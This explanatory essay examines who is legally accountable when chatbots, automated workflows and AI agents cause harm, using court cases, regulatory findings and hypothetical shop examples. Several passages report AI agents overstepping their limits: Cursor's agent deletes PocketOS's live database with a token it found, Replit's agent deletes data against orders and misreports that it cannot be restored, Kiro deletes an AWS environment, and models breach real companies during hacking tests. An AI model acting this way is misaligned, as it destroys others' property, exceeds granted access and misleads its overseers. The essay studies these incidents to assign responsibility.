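The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is an expert group that publishes statements on how English private law applies to new technology, but it can't make law. On 7 July 2026, after a public consultation, it published the final version of its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), one of several law-firm guides to the statement, says that it doesn't bind judges but that they are likely to find it persuasive.

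The UKJT's position is that an AI system has no legal personality, so it can't be liable for anything. Employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, but a business can't be vicariously liable for what its chatbot says, because a chatbot isn't a person and so commits no wrong. Schneier wants the law to treat AI systems like the human writers and agents they replace. On the UKJT's account, English courts would have to reach that result by asking instead whether the chatbot's statement was in effect the company's own.

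Whether a company is responsible for a chatbot's misstatements depends on how the company presents the bot. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a business may be representing that everything on its website, including a chatbot, has its authority. A court would then probably treat the bot's statements as coming from the business. Someone who merely passes on text as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy.

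The claimant may also have to show carelessness, and it's hard to say what carelessness would mean for a language model. The UKJT suggests looking instead at the human decisions that allowed the false output, such as those in design, testing and deployment. If a bank launched a chatbot without ever testing it on questions about overdraft fees, the negligent act would be the decision to launch it.

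This fits the claim that the people who configure a system remain accountable for it, but it creates a practical problem for claimants because the company holds the evidence about testing. Walters lost partly because he couldn't show what a careful company would have done. Moffatt didn't have to show this because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what it had done.

Deceit is much harder to establish. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the UKJT as requiring that the developer or user intended the AI to produce the false output, or was reckless about whether it was true. They must also have intended somebody to believe it. An ordinary chatbot mistake wouldn't qualify, but it might be deceit if a company learned that its chatbot was promising customers a nonexistent discount and left it running because sales had gone up.

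The UKJT changed its position on defamation between the draft and the final statement. The draft distinguished the primary publisher, who creates a defamatory statement, from secondary publishers, who spread it. Nobody is clearly the primary publisher when a model composes the text. In the final version, a publisher is anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Mishcon de Reya explains that somebody is more likely to meet this test if they review the output before it appears, or if they deliberately use the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. Google's overviews look like a fairly clear example of such deliberate use. A private reply to a single user, like the one Riehl received, is a more doubtful example.

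The first of these factors, having an employee check the bot's answers, makes mistakes less likely, but it may also make the company easier to identify as the publisher of any that remain.

### The shop's bot invents an exception for gifts

Suppose the shop installs a generative chatbot and gives it the 30-day refund policy, which doesn't mention gifts. In November a customer asks whether she can return a $150 coat after Christmas if her sister doesn't like it. The bot replies that she can return gifts until the end of January. She buys the coat, her sister doesn't like it, and in January the shop refuses a refund because its policy has no exception for gifts.

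Nobody at the shop decided to offer the exception. The model may have produced it because many shops extend their return periods at Christmas. But people at the shop or its supplier made decisions that allowed the mistake. For instance, they left gifts out of the policy and didn't instruct the bot to pass on questions the policy didn't cover. Perhaps nobody tested it with questions about presents, though these are common in November.

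The customer doesn't need to work out which of these decisions mattered. The basic requirement for misrepresentation in English law is a false statement by one party, or its agent, that leads the other to enter a contract (Young, 2026, *When chatbots mislead*). The bot appeared on the shop's website as its customer service, so a court would probably attribute the bot's statement to the shop, and the customer bought the coat because of that statement. Under the reasoning in Moffatt's case, it wouldn't matter that the correct policy was one click away.

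Her sister might find it harder to complain. Suppose the sister had asked the bot herself after the coat arrived, and had waited until January because of its answer. She would have relied on the answer just as much, but she didn't buy anything from the shop, so she would need to argue that the shop still owed her a duty of care.

A line under the chat window saying that answers may contain mistakes would help the shop somewhat. It would help more if the bot had also told her that it couldn't confirm the rule for gifts and that she should ask staff. Her position would then have been more like Riehl's, because she would have had a specific reason to doubt the answer. But customers would have little use for a bot that attached such a warning to every reply.

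The shop could instead script this part of the bot, so that the software displays the written policy whenever somebody asks about refunds and the model doesn't compose an answer. Adding a sentence about gifts to the policy would also help, but if the model still composed the answers, it might get some of them wrong.

Proving what the bot told her may be harder than proving what a web page showed. The bot could answer the same question differently in January, and no public archive holds a copy of her chat. Moffatt had a screenshot, but a customer without one depends on the shop's transcripts, if it keeps them. To find out why the bot gave that answer, the shop would need to know which model, instructions and documents the bot used that day, and the supplier may have changed all of them since.

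## Who answers for what an automated workflow does?

A scripted chatbot only displays what somebody wrote. An automated workflow also follows a script, but it makes payments, cancels orders or sends bills, often before anyone looks at the result. Finding out who decided what can take an official investigation, although it should be easier than with a generative chatbot because a person wrote every rule. Even then, the people identified don't always have to answer for what they did.

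### Trigger, condition, action

A workflow rule has three parts. The trigger is the event that starts it, the condition is a test, and the action is what the software does if the test passes. In the shop's refund workflow, the trigger is a customer submitting a form. The condition is that she is asking for no more than $200 and bought the item in the last 30 days. The action is a payment to her card. Large workflows chain many of these rules together.

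Such rules are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. If the shop pays a refund it shouldn't have paid, someone can trace the payment back to the rule that allowed it and run the same request again to check. If the shop keeps a log of changes, it can also look up who wrote, approved and released the rule, although in a small shop one person may have done all three.

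Several things can still obscure who is responsible. A workflow may process thousands of cases a day, so that nobody looks at any particular one, or it may cause harm within minutes. There may be nobody who remembers why the code is there. Staff also tend to defer to the system. An employee who tells a customer that the computer has declined her refund may not know which rule it applied, let alone who could change it.

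### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares that nobody wanted for 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to decisions over nine years:

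- **2003:** Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
- **2005:** Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed trades and told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody tested Power Peg again afterwards.
- **July 2012:** Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the old function's on-switch for it. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
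- **1 August, from 8.01 a.m.:** Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff didn't usually read these messages, which Knight hadn't designed as alerts.
- **1 August, from 9.30 a.m.:** The market opened, and customers' orders switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, it carried on trading after it had filled each order. It turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades.
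- **During the 45 minutes:** Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This switched on Power Peg there too.

All those trades resulted from code that someone at Knight had written, moved or failed to delete. The SEC thought a simple double-check in July could have prevented the episode. While it was happening, managers saw a huge position building up in an account that held trades from several sources, but they couldn't quickly tell where it was coming from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that would stop the trading.

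Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems needed similar protection.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case, which was the first time the regulator had enforced its rule that brokers must control the risks of their access to the market (SEC, 2013). The trading loss harmed the company much more, taking it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

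The order is against the firm alone, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The rule is meant to make one individual answerable, because it requires the chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was an accident, but called the certificate defective and counted it as a violation by the firm.

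The order doesn't name the technician who missed the eighth server. That seems fair, since the slip would have done far less damage if Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003 or tested it in 2005. But the order doesn't name the people who made those earlier decisions either. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, even though the SEC could date almost every step.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Nobody at Knight wanted the software to do what it did. Robodebt, which the Australian government used to reclaim welfare payments it thought it had overpaid, failed mainly because the rule itself was wrong.

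The scheme relied heavily on income averaging. Suppose a student earns $13,000 between January and June, then loses her job and claims benefits for the rest of the year. Averaging spreads her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $500 in each of them, including those when she earned nothing. She therefore seems to have claimed benefits she wasn't entitled to, and she receives a demand for a debt she doesn't owe.

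Robodebt's calculation is simple and anyone can repeat it. But *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), in which Australia's financial regulator, APRA, summarises the official inquiry, reports that the scheme produced inaccurate results and didn't comply with the law on how to calculate income. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. In that time the government claimed $1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

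After deciding to average incomes, officials expanded the scheme from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week by the run-up to Christmas 2016, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful* in the Australian law journal LSJ. Checking each of those notices for even ten minutes would have taken about 90 full-time staff. The government also used private debt collectors and kept the scheme going for nearly three more years despite complaints and challenges.

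Outside checks didn't end the scheme quickly either. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under Commissioner Catherine Holmes, said the bodies that might have stopped it "did not or could not" prevent it from continuing. These included the lawyers involved, the tribunal that reviews government decisions, the ombudsman and the information commissioner.

Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised for Robodebt in June 2020. An apology isn't accountability in Bovens's sense unless somebody can question the person who makes it. The royal commission could question him, and it heard 115 witnesses. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

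But a royal commission can only recommend consequences. This one recommended strengthening accountability in the public service, especially among senior executives. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) records that the commission also recommended, in a sealed chapter, referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. Someone who had received a false debt notice could therefore read more than 990 pages about how the scheme worked without learning whom the commission had referred.

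### A computer renews an insurance policy

The American insurer State Farm once tried to avoid the consequences of a workflow by blaming the computer. Its customer Alfred Bockhorst had let his car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12.45 a.m. on 4 October he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' cover to State Farm's local agent and told him what had happened. The agent collected the cheque at about 1 p.m. and sent it to the regional office, but didn't mention the accident or the time.

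By Monday, a claims adjuster and the claims superintendent both knew about the accident. The company's computer had no information about it and renewed the policy with effect from 12.01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the crash. State Farm posted the renewal to Bockhorst on 10 October and didn't tell him until mid-November that he wasn't covered.

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), State Farm argued that it had never chosen to cover Bockhorst because a computer's "inexorable processes" had renewed his policy. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit disagreed. It wrote that "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault", since a computer works only from the information and directions that people give it.

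They could also point to the human errors. If the agent had mentioned the accident, nobody would have entered the payment into the computer. If he had given the time, the policy would have restarted at 1 p.m. instead of 12.01 a.m., which was apparently the default for payments that arrived without a time.

The line about the computer makes the ruling sound broader than it was. State Farm lost because several of its employees knew about the accident before the renewal went out, and the judges treated the renewal as giving up the company's right to refuse. The renewals division may have found out too late, but that didn't excuse State Farm, since a company "must be charged with what the other hand knows and does". Bockhorst would have had a harder case if he had told nobody about the accident.

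The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a later American model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, states a more general rule. Under Section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. An electronic agent is any program that acts without a person's review, with or without AI. The law firm Proskauer's blog post *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted the Act.

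The official comments describe a carmaker whose computer orders parts whenever incoming information falls within preset limits, and a supplier whose computer accepts the order in the same way. No one at either company decides to make that particular contract. The comments place the intention earlier, in "the programing and use of the machine". They treat the program as a tool and say that whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results.

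However, the Act does not change the law of mistake. The carmaker has placed an order under the Act, but the law of mistake still determines whether it can get out of an order for 10,000 gearboxes when it needed ten.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

A cryptocurrency dispute in Singapore raised that problem. On 19 April 2017, automated systems on the exchange Quoine completed 13 trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2, the trading firm that had profited, sued.

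B2C2's software based its prices on other orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote almost all of it, wanted it to keep running even when there were too few orders, so he set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for selling one ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

Quoine's own program placed most of the orders that kept its market supplied. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing orders. Over the next six days the existing orders dwindled. This distorted Quoine's automatic valuation of its customers' positions, and its software flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as at risk of not repaying. The software then bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was Boonen's fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether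 that would normally have fetched about 12.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because of a mistake. The same court had accepted that argument for Digilandmall's underpriced printers, but the buyers there knew about the mistake when they placed their orders. At B2C2 nobody knew about the trades until the next morning.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew, because a deterministic program does only what it has been programmed to do. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They also counted anything he learned after writing the program but before the trades, so a programmer who finds out about a mistake and leaves the software running to profit from it can't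 rely on having been innocent when he wrote it.

The majority found that Boonen had chosen the price to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely. He could have foreseen these trades only by predicting a "perfect storm" that began with Quoine's passwords. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly. They hadn't been mistaken about the terms of the trades, since both sides' programs had worked as designed. Quoine was therefore liable for cancelling trades that its own terms described as irreversible.

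Jonathan Mance, who dissented, thought it made no sense to ask what Boonen had foreseen months earlier. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. Boonen had more or less answered that the next morning, when he emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine cancel the trades because nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

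Quoine had argued for a similar test, based on what the parties would have agreed to if they had met on a trading floor just before the trades. The majority rejected it as artificial because the parties had agreed to trade through algorithms and hadn't bargained for a chance to review the results.

The majority's test focuses on the person who configured the system. As a result, a programmer who has barely thought about unusual conditions may be in a better position than one who has considered them carefully. What the programmer ought to have known also counts, but this only partly fixes the problem, because the other side must then also show that he behaved improperly.

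### When a language model takes over one step

Suppose the shop adds a language model to its refund workflow. The model reads each customer's message and labels the item as faulty or unwanted. Fixed rules then refund faulty items at any time but unwanted ones only within 30 days. A customer writes after 60 days that the colour of her coat is "all wrong". The model labels the coat as faulty, and the workflow refunds her.

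An investigator can trace the payment back to the rule, and the rule back to the label, but no further. The majority in Singapore would first ask why the programmer had made the software produce this output, but no programmer did. They confined their test to deterministic programs. The trial judge in the same case expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be "said to have a mind of its own". The American Act's drafters also foresaw electronic agents that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left the courts to interpret the Act accordingly.

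Making the model's answers repeatable wouldn't solve the problem. The Singapore judges defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and took this to mean that it does just what its programmer told it to. Repeatable output from a language model doesn't imply that. The shop may be able to configure the model to nearly always give the same message the same label, but nobody can be sure which label that will be without trying it.

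Parts of the test still apply. The judges were interested in the type of mistake rather than its exact details, so it would matter if the shop's programmer knew that the model often confused complaints about colour with faults. What people learn later probably becomes more important. A manager who sees a week of wrong labels and leaves the model running knows far more about the problem than Boonen did.

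Mance's test needs less adjustment, because it doesn't depend on how the program works or what its programmer expected. But it does require an outcome that any reasonable person would recognise as an error. Ether at 250 times its price was an easy case, whereas people might well disagree about whether a coat in the wrong colour is an error.

The fixed steps are as traceable as before. Somebody decided that the model's label alone was enough to release the money. That person could instead have sent every claim for a fault after 30 days to an employee.

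### The shop's limit becomes $20,000

Suppose the shop's workflow has no language model, but the employee who sets it up enters the limit as $20,000 instead of $200. The old payment software counted in cents, so it recorded the limit as 20,000, and the employee copied that number into a field that takes dollars.

The old software rejected refund requests above $200, but the new workflow pays them. Overnight, one customer gets $900 for a watch that the policy excludes. Another leaves out the decimal point when asking for $19.00 for a scarf and receives $1,900. By morning the shop has paid 40 refunds that it didn't owe.

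The $1,900 payment for a scarf followed directly from the number the employee typed, although no one chose to pay that amount. Other people could also have prevented it. A colleague could have tested the workflow with a request for $201, the software's supplier could have put a dollar sign beside the field, and whoever designed the workflow could have capped the total it paid in one night. When the shop's refund page wrongly showed 90 days, any reader had a chance to spot the error before the shop lost money, but the workflow sent the money before anyone saw the number.

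The change log should show which account entered the limit and when, but if all the staff share a login, it won't show which person entered it. If the software stores only its current settings, correcting the limit may erase the evidence of what it was.

The shop bears the loss first, and blaming the computer is unlikely to help it recover the money. The scarf customer will probably have to repay the excess, since she knows what she paid. The watch customer may have a better argument, especially if staff notice her refund and say nothing for a month, as State Farm's staff did.

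The opposite mistake could last much longer. If the employee enters 200 in a field that takes cents, the limit becomes $2, and the workflow refuses almost every request. The shop loses nothing, so it has little reason to investigate. A customer who complains may reach an assistant who looks up her request and tells her it is over the limit.

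## What do people decide when they set up an AI agent, and what do they leave open?

The workflow applied the refund limit exactly as the employee had mistyped it. A shop that sets up an AI agent can leave out the limit, and the agent will still issue refunds. The staff decide what the agent should achieve, what it can use and when it has to ask a person. The model fills in the rest as it works, including many details the staff never thought about.

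Since mid-2025, several AI agents have deleted live data or broken into other companies' systems, and the companies involved have often blamed the settings. A list of the settings makes that explanation easier to judge.

### Eleven things to set

Suppose the shop buys a customer-service agent from a software supplier, which built it on another company's model. The shop is the deployer and the supplier is the system provider. The table describes common arrangements, but products differ a lot.

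| What people set | Who usually sets it | A common default | What remains for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer trains it and the system provider picks it | The provider's current model, which may change without any action by the deployer | Every output, within the limits below |
| Goal and instructions | The provider writes general instructions, the deployer adds its own, and the user gives the task | The provider's instructions alone | What the words mean in cases they don't mention |
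| Tools | The provider offers them and the deployer switches them on | Whatever the provider switched on | Which tool to use, when, and with what inputs, such as the amount of a refund |
| Credentials (passwords and keys to other systems) | The deployer or the user | The full rights of whoever logged in | Which credential to use, including any it comes across |
| Data access | The deployer or the user | Everything in the folder or account they connect | What to read and how to interpret it |
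| Triggers and running time | The deployer or the user | It starts when someone gives it a task | How many steps to take, and when the task is finished |
| Memory (notes it keeps between tasks) | The provider builds it, and the deployer or user switches it on | Some products start afresh each time, while others carry notes over | What to save, and when to rely on it |
| Approval points | The provider sets them, and the deployer or user may change them | It asks before sensitive actions | What to propose |
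| Spending caps | The deployer, the provider or a payment company | Sometimes none, apart from the money in the account | How to spend whatever the cap allows |
| Monitoring | The provider builds the logs and the deployer decides who reads them | The software keeps a log that nobody has to read | The wording of any summary it writes of its own work |
| Means of stopping it | The provider builds them and the deployer decides who can use them | A user can stop a task that she is watching | Nothing, if the switch works from outside the model |

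No party in the table has all the knowledge it needs. IMDA observes that developers are usually best placed to shape an agent's abilities and safety, but have limited insight into how people will use it. Companies later in the supply chain know more about how the agent is used but are less able to change the model's basic behaviour. The shop, for example, knows that customers buy coats as presents in November, but it can't retrain the model.

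Tools and credentials are easy to confuse. If the refund tool can only send money back to the card that paid, that is all the agent can do with it. If the shop instead gives the agent the owner's login to the payment account, the agent may also be able to pay a stranger or change the shop's bank details, although nobody wanted it to do either.

Someone, usually the supplier, has also chosen each default, and the shop adopts that choice by leaving it unchanged. IMDA describes OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, as designed to do a wide variety of tasks out of the box through broad default access to the user's device. Cursor's *Agent Security*, the documentation for a popular coding agent, describes a more cautious default, under which the agent needs the user's approval before it runs a command. Someone who installs both and changes nothing has given the two agents quite different permissions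 without choosing either set.

People also keep configuring an agent after it has started work. When Anthropic's Claude Code prompts a user for permission to run a command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic, for many commands this saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project. So an employee in a hurry may be setting the agent's permissions for months. Her employer can prevent some of this if it has set up centrally managed settings that she can't override.

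Memory has a similar effect, but the agent writes the rule itself once a person has switched memory on. An agent that once waived postage for an unhappy customer might save a note that unhappy customers don't pay postage, and apply it from then on.

### A refund cap written in two ways

The shop can tell the agent never to refund more than $200. This is an instructed limit, which holds only if the model follows it. Or the shop can have a programmer make the refund tool reject any amount above $200. This is an enforced limit, which holds whatever the model outputs.

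Suppose a customer wants $350 back for a suit and writes that the manager has already agreed. If the refund cap is only an instruction, the model will probably refuse. It may refuse a thousand such customers in a row, but the shop loses $350 if it believes one of them. If the tool enforces the cap, it will return an error even when the customer has persuaded the model.

Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction between permission rules, which Claude Code itself enforces, and written instructions, which only "shape what Claude tries to do". Course slides from the University of Texas at Austin divide an agent's permissions into what it can touch and when it must ask. They describe the limits on what it can touch as holding "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

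An enforced limit covers only what the code checks. A tool that rejects a $350 payment will still make two payments of $175 unless the programmer also capped the total for each order. Anthropic warns of a similar weakness in its own rules. A rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, doesn't catch the same command in a slightly different form. For a firmer boundary, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks an agent can reach however it words its commands.

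Instructions are still useful where a program can't apply the test. "Don't refund clothes that have obviously been worn" is a sensible instruction for an agent but would be hard to write as a fixed rule. Relying on an instruction is dangerous when the company is trying to prevent something it can't allow to happen.

Approval points combine the two. The software enforces the pause, but an assistant who has to approve 60 refunds an hour will probably stop reading the requests, and the log will still show that she approved every one.

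### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database, which was on servers run by a cloud company called Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this account:

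1. The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test version of its software, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It set about fixing this by deleting a volume, which is a block of storage on Railway's servers. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a way to do so and found an API token, a key that lets one program send orders to another. The token was in a file that had nothing to do with the job.
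4. It sent Railway one deletion request. The volume held the live database.
5. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups stored with it went too.

The deletion took nine seconds. The most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the missing data by 27 April.

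Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it listed the rules it had broken. He calls the reply a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* is more cautious, because a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, and agents can be sycophantic. A model will probably produce an apology when an angry user asks for one, whether or not the apology describes what went wrong.

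The reply is better evidence of what the rules were, since Crane says they match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. One rule prohibited destructive "git" commands, such as those that overwrite a project's saved history, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover it. Most people would see that the rule was meant to prevent this sort of thing, but it left the model to infer that.

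### Who had made the deletion possible

Someone at PocketOS created the token to add and remove web addresses, and left it where the agent could read it. When critics said that the company had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Crane did not intend to give the agent the token, but an agent that can read a company's files can use any key it finds in them, so whoever decides what it can read also decides which keys it can use.

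Crane's better defence is that he didn't know what the token could do. He says Railway's process for creating it gave no warning that it could also delete live data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, largely concedes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had access to everything in the account. Tokens with narrower access existed, but the process didn't make it obvious which kind to pick.

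The two men disagree about whether a more restricted token was available. Crane says every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists tokens that work only for one workspace or one project, and tokens with more specific permissions that outside apps can get. Both may be partly right. As Abdelwahab describes them, the workspace and project tokens limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A token created to manage web addresses, and limited to PocketOS's live project, might still have been able to delete that project's database.

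Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API, which programs use, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups, which Abdelwahab says had only looked unavailable.

Somebody at Railway had probably already heard about this problem. On 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS lost its data, another customer had deleted the wrong volume in the same way. The customer asked on Railway's forum whether the volume could be recovered (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied, apparently before the change, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that this was in the documentation. Railway's chief executive, however, wrote in response to Crane's post that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

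Cursor's part is harder to assess. The agent deleted the volume by running a command, and Cursor had documented by May 2026 at the latest that commands need the user's approval by default. Somebody at PocketOS may therefore have switched approvals off or approved the command without reading it properly, or the safeguard may have failed. Crane accuses Cursor of not living up to its safety claims, but he doesn't say which setting he used. Cursor has more to explain if the safeguard failed than if Crane removed the check himself by switching approvals off. In a later version of the documentation, Cursor describes the settings that let commands run without a prompt as "best-effort guardrails" rather than a hard security boundary.

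Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the backup arrangements, and says he will write separately about the model's role. Anthropic trained the model, and Cursor built the product around it. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company by the time Railway recovered the data.

### Replit and Amazon

A similar deletion in July 2025 involved fewer companies. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database even though he had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones.

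Lemkin's ban on changes was an instructed limit, and Replit replaced it with an enforced one. Replit could do this more easily because it supplied both the agent and the database. PocketOS used Cursor's agent and Railway's database, so Cursor couldn't have added a delay to Railway's deletions, and Railway couldn't have changed what Cursor's agent asked its users to approve.

Amazon had even more control over the arrangement, since it both made the agent and used it. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved in a 13-hour outage at the company's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. The report relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of it, engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

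Amazon responded that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage had affected one service, a tool for tracking customers' costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it does anything, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

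The two accounts are compatible. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did, and the engineer's permissions may well have been too broad. But if Kiro asks before it acts, somebody either approved the deletion or had told it not to ask. A source in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* says the engineers let the agent deal with the issue "without intervention".

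Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the mistake, but an AI agent did. The case of the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April supports Amazon's argument, because it shows that people do make such mistakes. But the permissions an engineer can safely have depend partly on what she is likely to do with them, and most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a fault in it. Letting an agent use the same permissions is a separate decision from giving them to the engineer, because the company can no longer rely on that hesitation.

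The engineer worked for Amazon, so Amazon was accountable to anyone affected by the outage, whether the engineer or Kiro was at fault. The phrase "user error" matters more to the companies that use Kiro, because it suggests that Amazon will blame them if Kiro deletes something of theirs.

### Tests that reached real companies

When AI developers test whether their models can break into computer systems, they are supposed to isolate the tests from the real world. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and Meta disclosed tests in which that isolation had failed. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic said its Claude models had breached three companies' systems since April, and that Meta said one of its models had hacked another company. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) attributes the Claude breaches to misconfigured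 evaluations.

Meta said that Irregular, an independent company that runs such tests for it, caused the misconfiguration that inadvertently gave the model internet access. Irregular didn't immediately respond to The Indian Express's request for comment.

A wrong setting explains more here than in the PocketOS case. Nobody wanted PocketOS's agent to delete anything, whereas a hacking test gives a model a reason to attack, so almost all the protection for outsiders comes from the isolation. Checking it is therefore more important, and Meta's explanation doesn't settle whose job that was. Meta chose to run the test, supplied the model and hired the tester, while the company that the model hacked made none of these decisions.

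### Does "misconfiguration" explain what happened?

The word is useful because it identifies a particular thing that people could have done differently. It also often suggests a repair, whereas "the AI went rogue" suggests none. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, and Railway's delay will protect its customers from people as well as agents.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition regulator, would probably agree. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports a speech in September in which Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when companies have claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had done what it was told. Brinsa, a consultant, thinks this is complicated by the PocketOS case, where the agent broke its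 written rules but never went beyond the access it had.

However, "misconfiguration" explains less than it seems to, because it implies that somebody departed from a correct configuration. Railway's API worked as documented. Crane maintains that his setup was exactly what the suppliers recommend, with their best model and explicit safety rules. If he is right, it would have been hard to say which setting was wrong before the agent showed that it could do harm.

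People also tend to use the word for the last human decision before the harm. If the SEC had looked only for that decision at Knight Capital, it could have stopped at the technician who missed the eighth server and left out the nine years in which nobody deleted the old code. At PocketOS, the last decisions were to leave a token in a file and to let the agent work there. Before that, somebody at Railway had designed a process that made the most powerful token the easiest to create, and somebody had decided that deletions by programs needed no delay.

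PocketOS lost its database both because the token was in that file and because the model treated deletion as a reasonable way to fix a credential. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the loss whatever the model did, and so would a model that asked before deleting anything. People had much better control over the token, which is a good reason to fix it first, but it wasn't the only cause.

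What a company sells may also affect which cause it names. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed the access controls, while Crane, who had set up the access, blamed the suppliers. Their explanations could all be true, but an outsider should ask each of them what else had to go wrong.

### The shop's agent keeps customers happy

Suppose the shop's owner sets up the agent by instructing it to "keep customers happy", giving it the 30-day refund policy and switching on the supplier's refund tool. The supplier leaves the tool's maximum refund amount blank because some of its customers sell furniture, which can require large refunds, and the owner leaves it blank too.

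On Saturday a courier's van breaks down, and 40 customers write to complain that their parcels are late. The refund policy covers returns but doesn't mention late deliveries. The agent offers the first customer a full refund and lets her keep the goods. She is delighted, so the agent saves a note that full refunds resolve delivery complaints and treats the other 39 customers the same way. By Monday morning it has paid out $5,000.

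Nobody at the shop chose to refund late parcels. An investigator could find a wrong number in the workflow with the $20,000 limit, but there is no wrong number in the agent's setup. The agent pursued the goal it was given, and the customers are happy. The owner's mistake was to leave out her other goals, such as keeping the shop in business.

Several people could have changed the outcome. The owner could have written a better instruction, filled in the blank field or set the software to alert her to large totals. The supplier could have made the tool require a limit before it would run. The model's developer could perhaps have trained the model to be more careful with other people's money, though the developer could not have known the shop's policy on late parcels.

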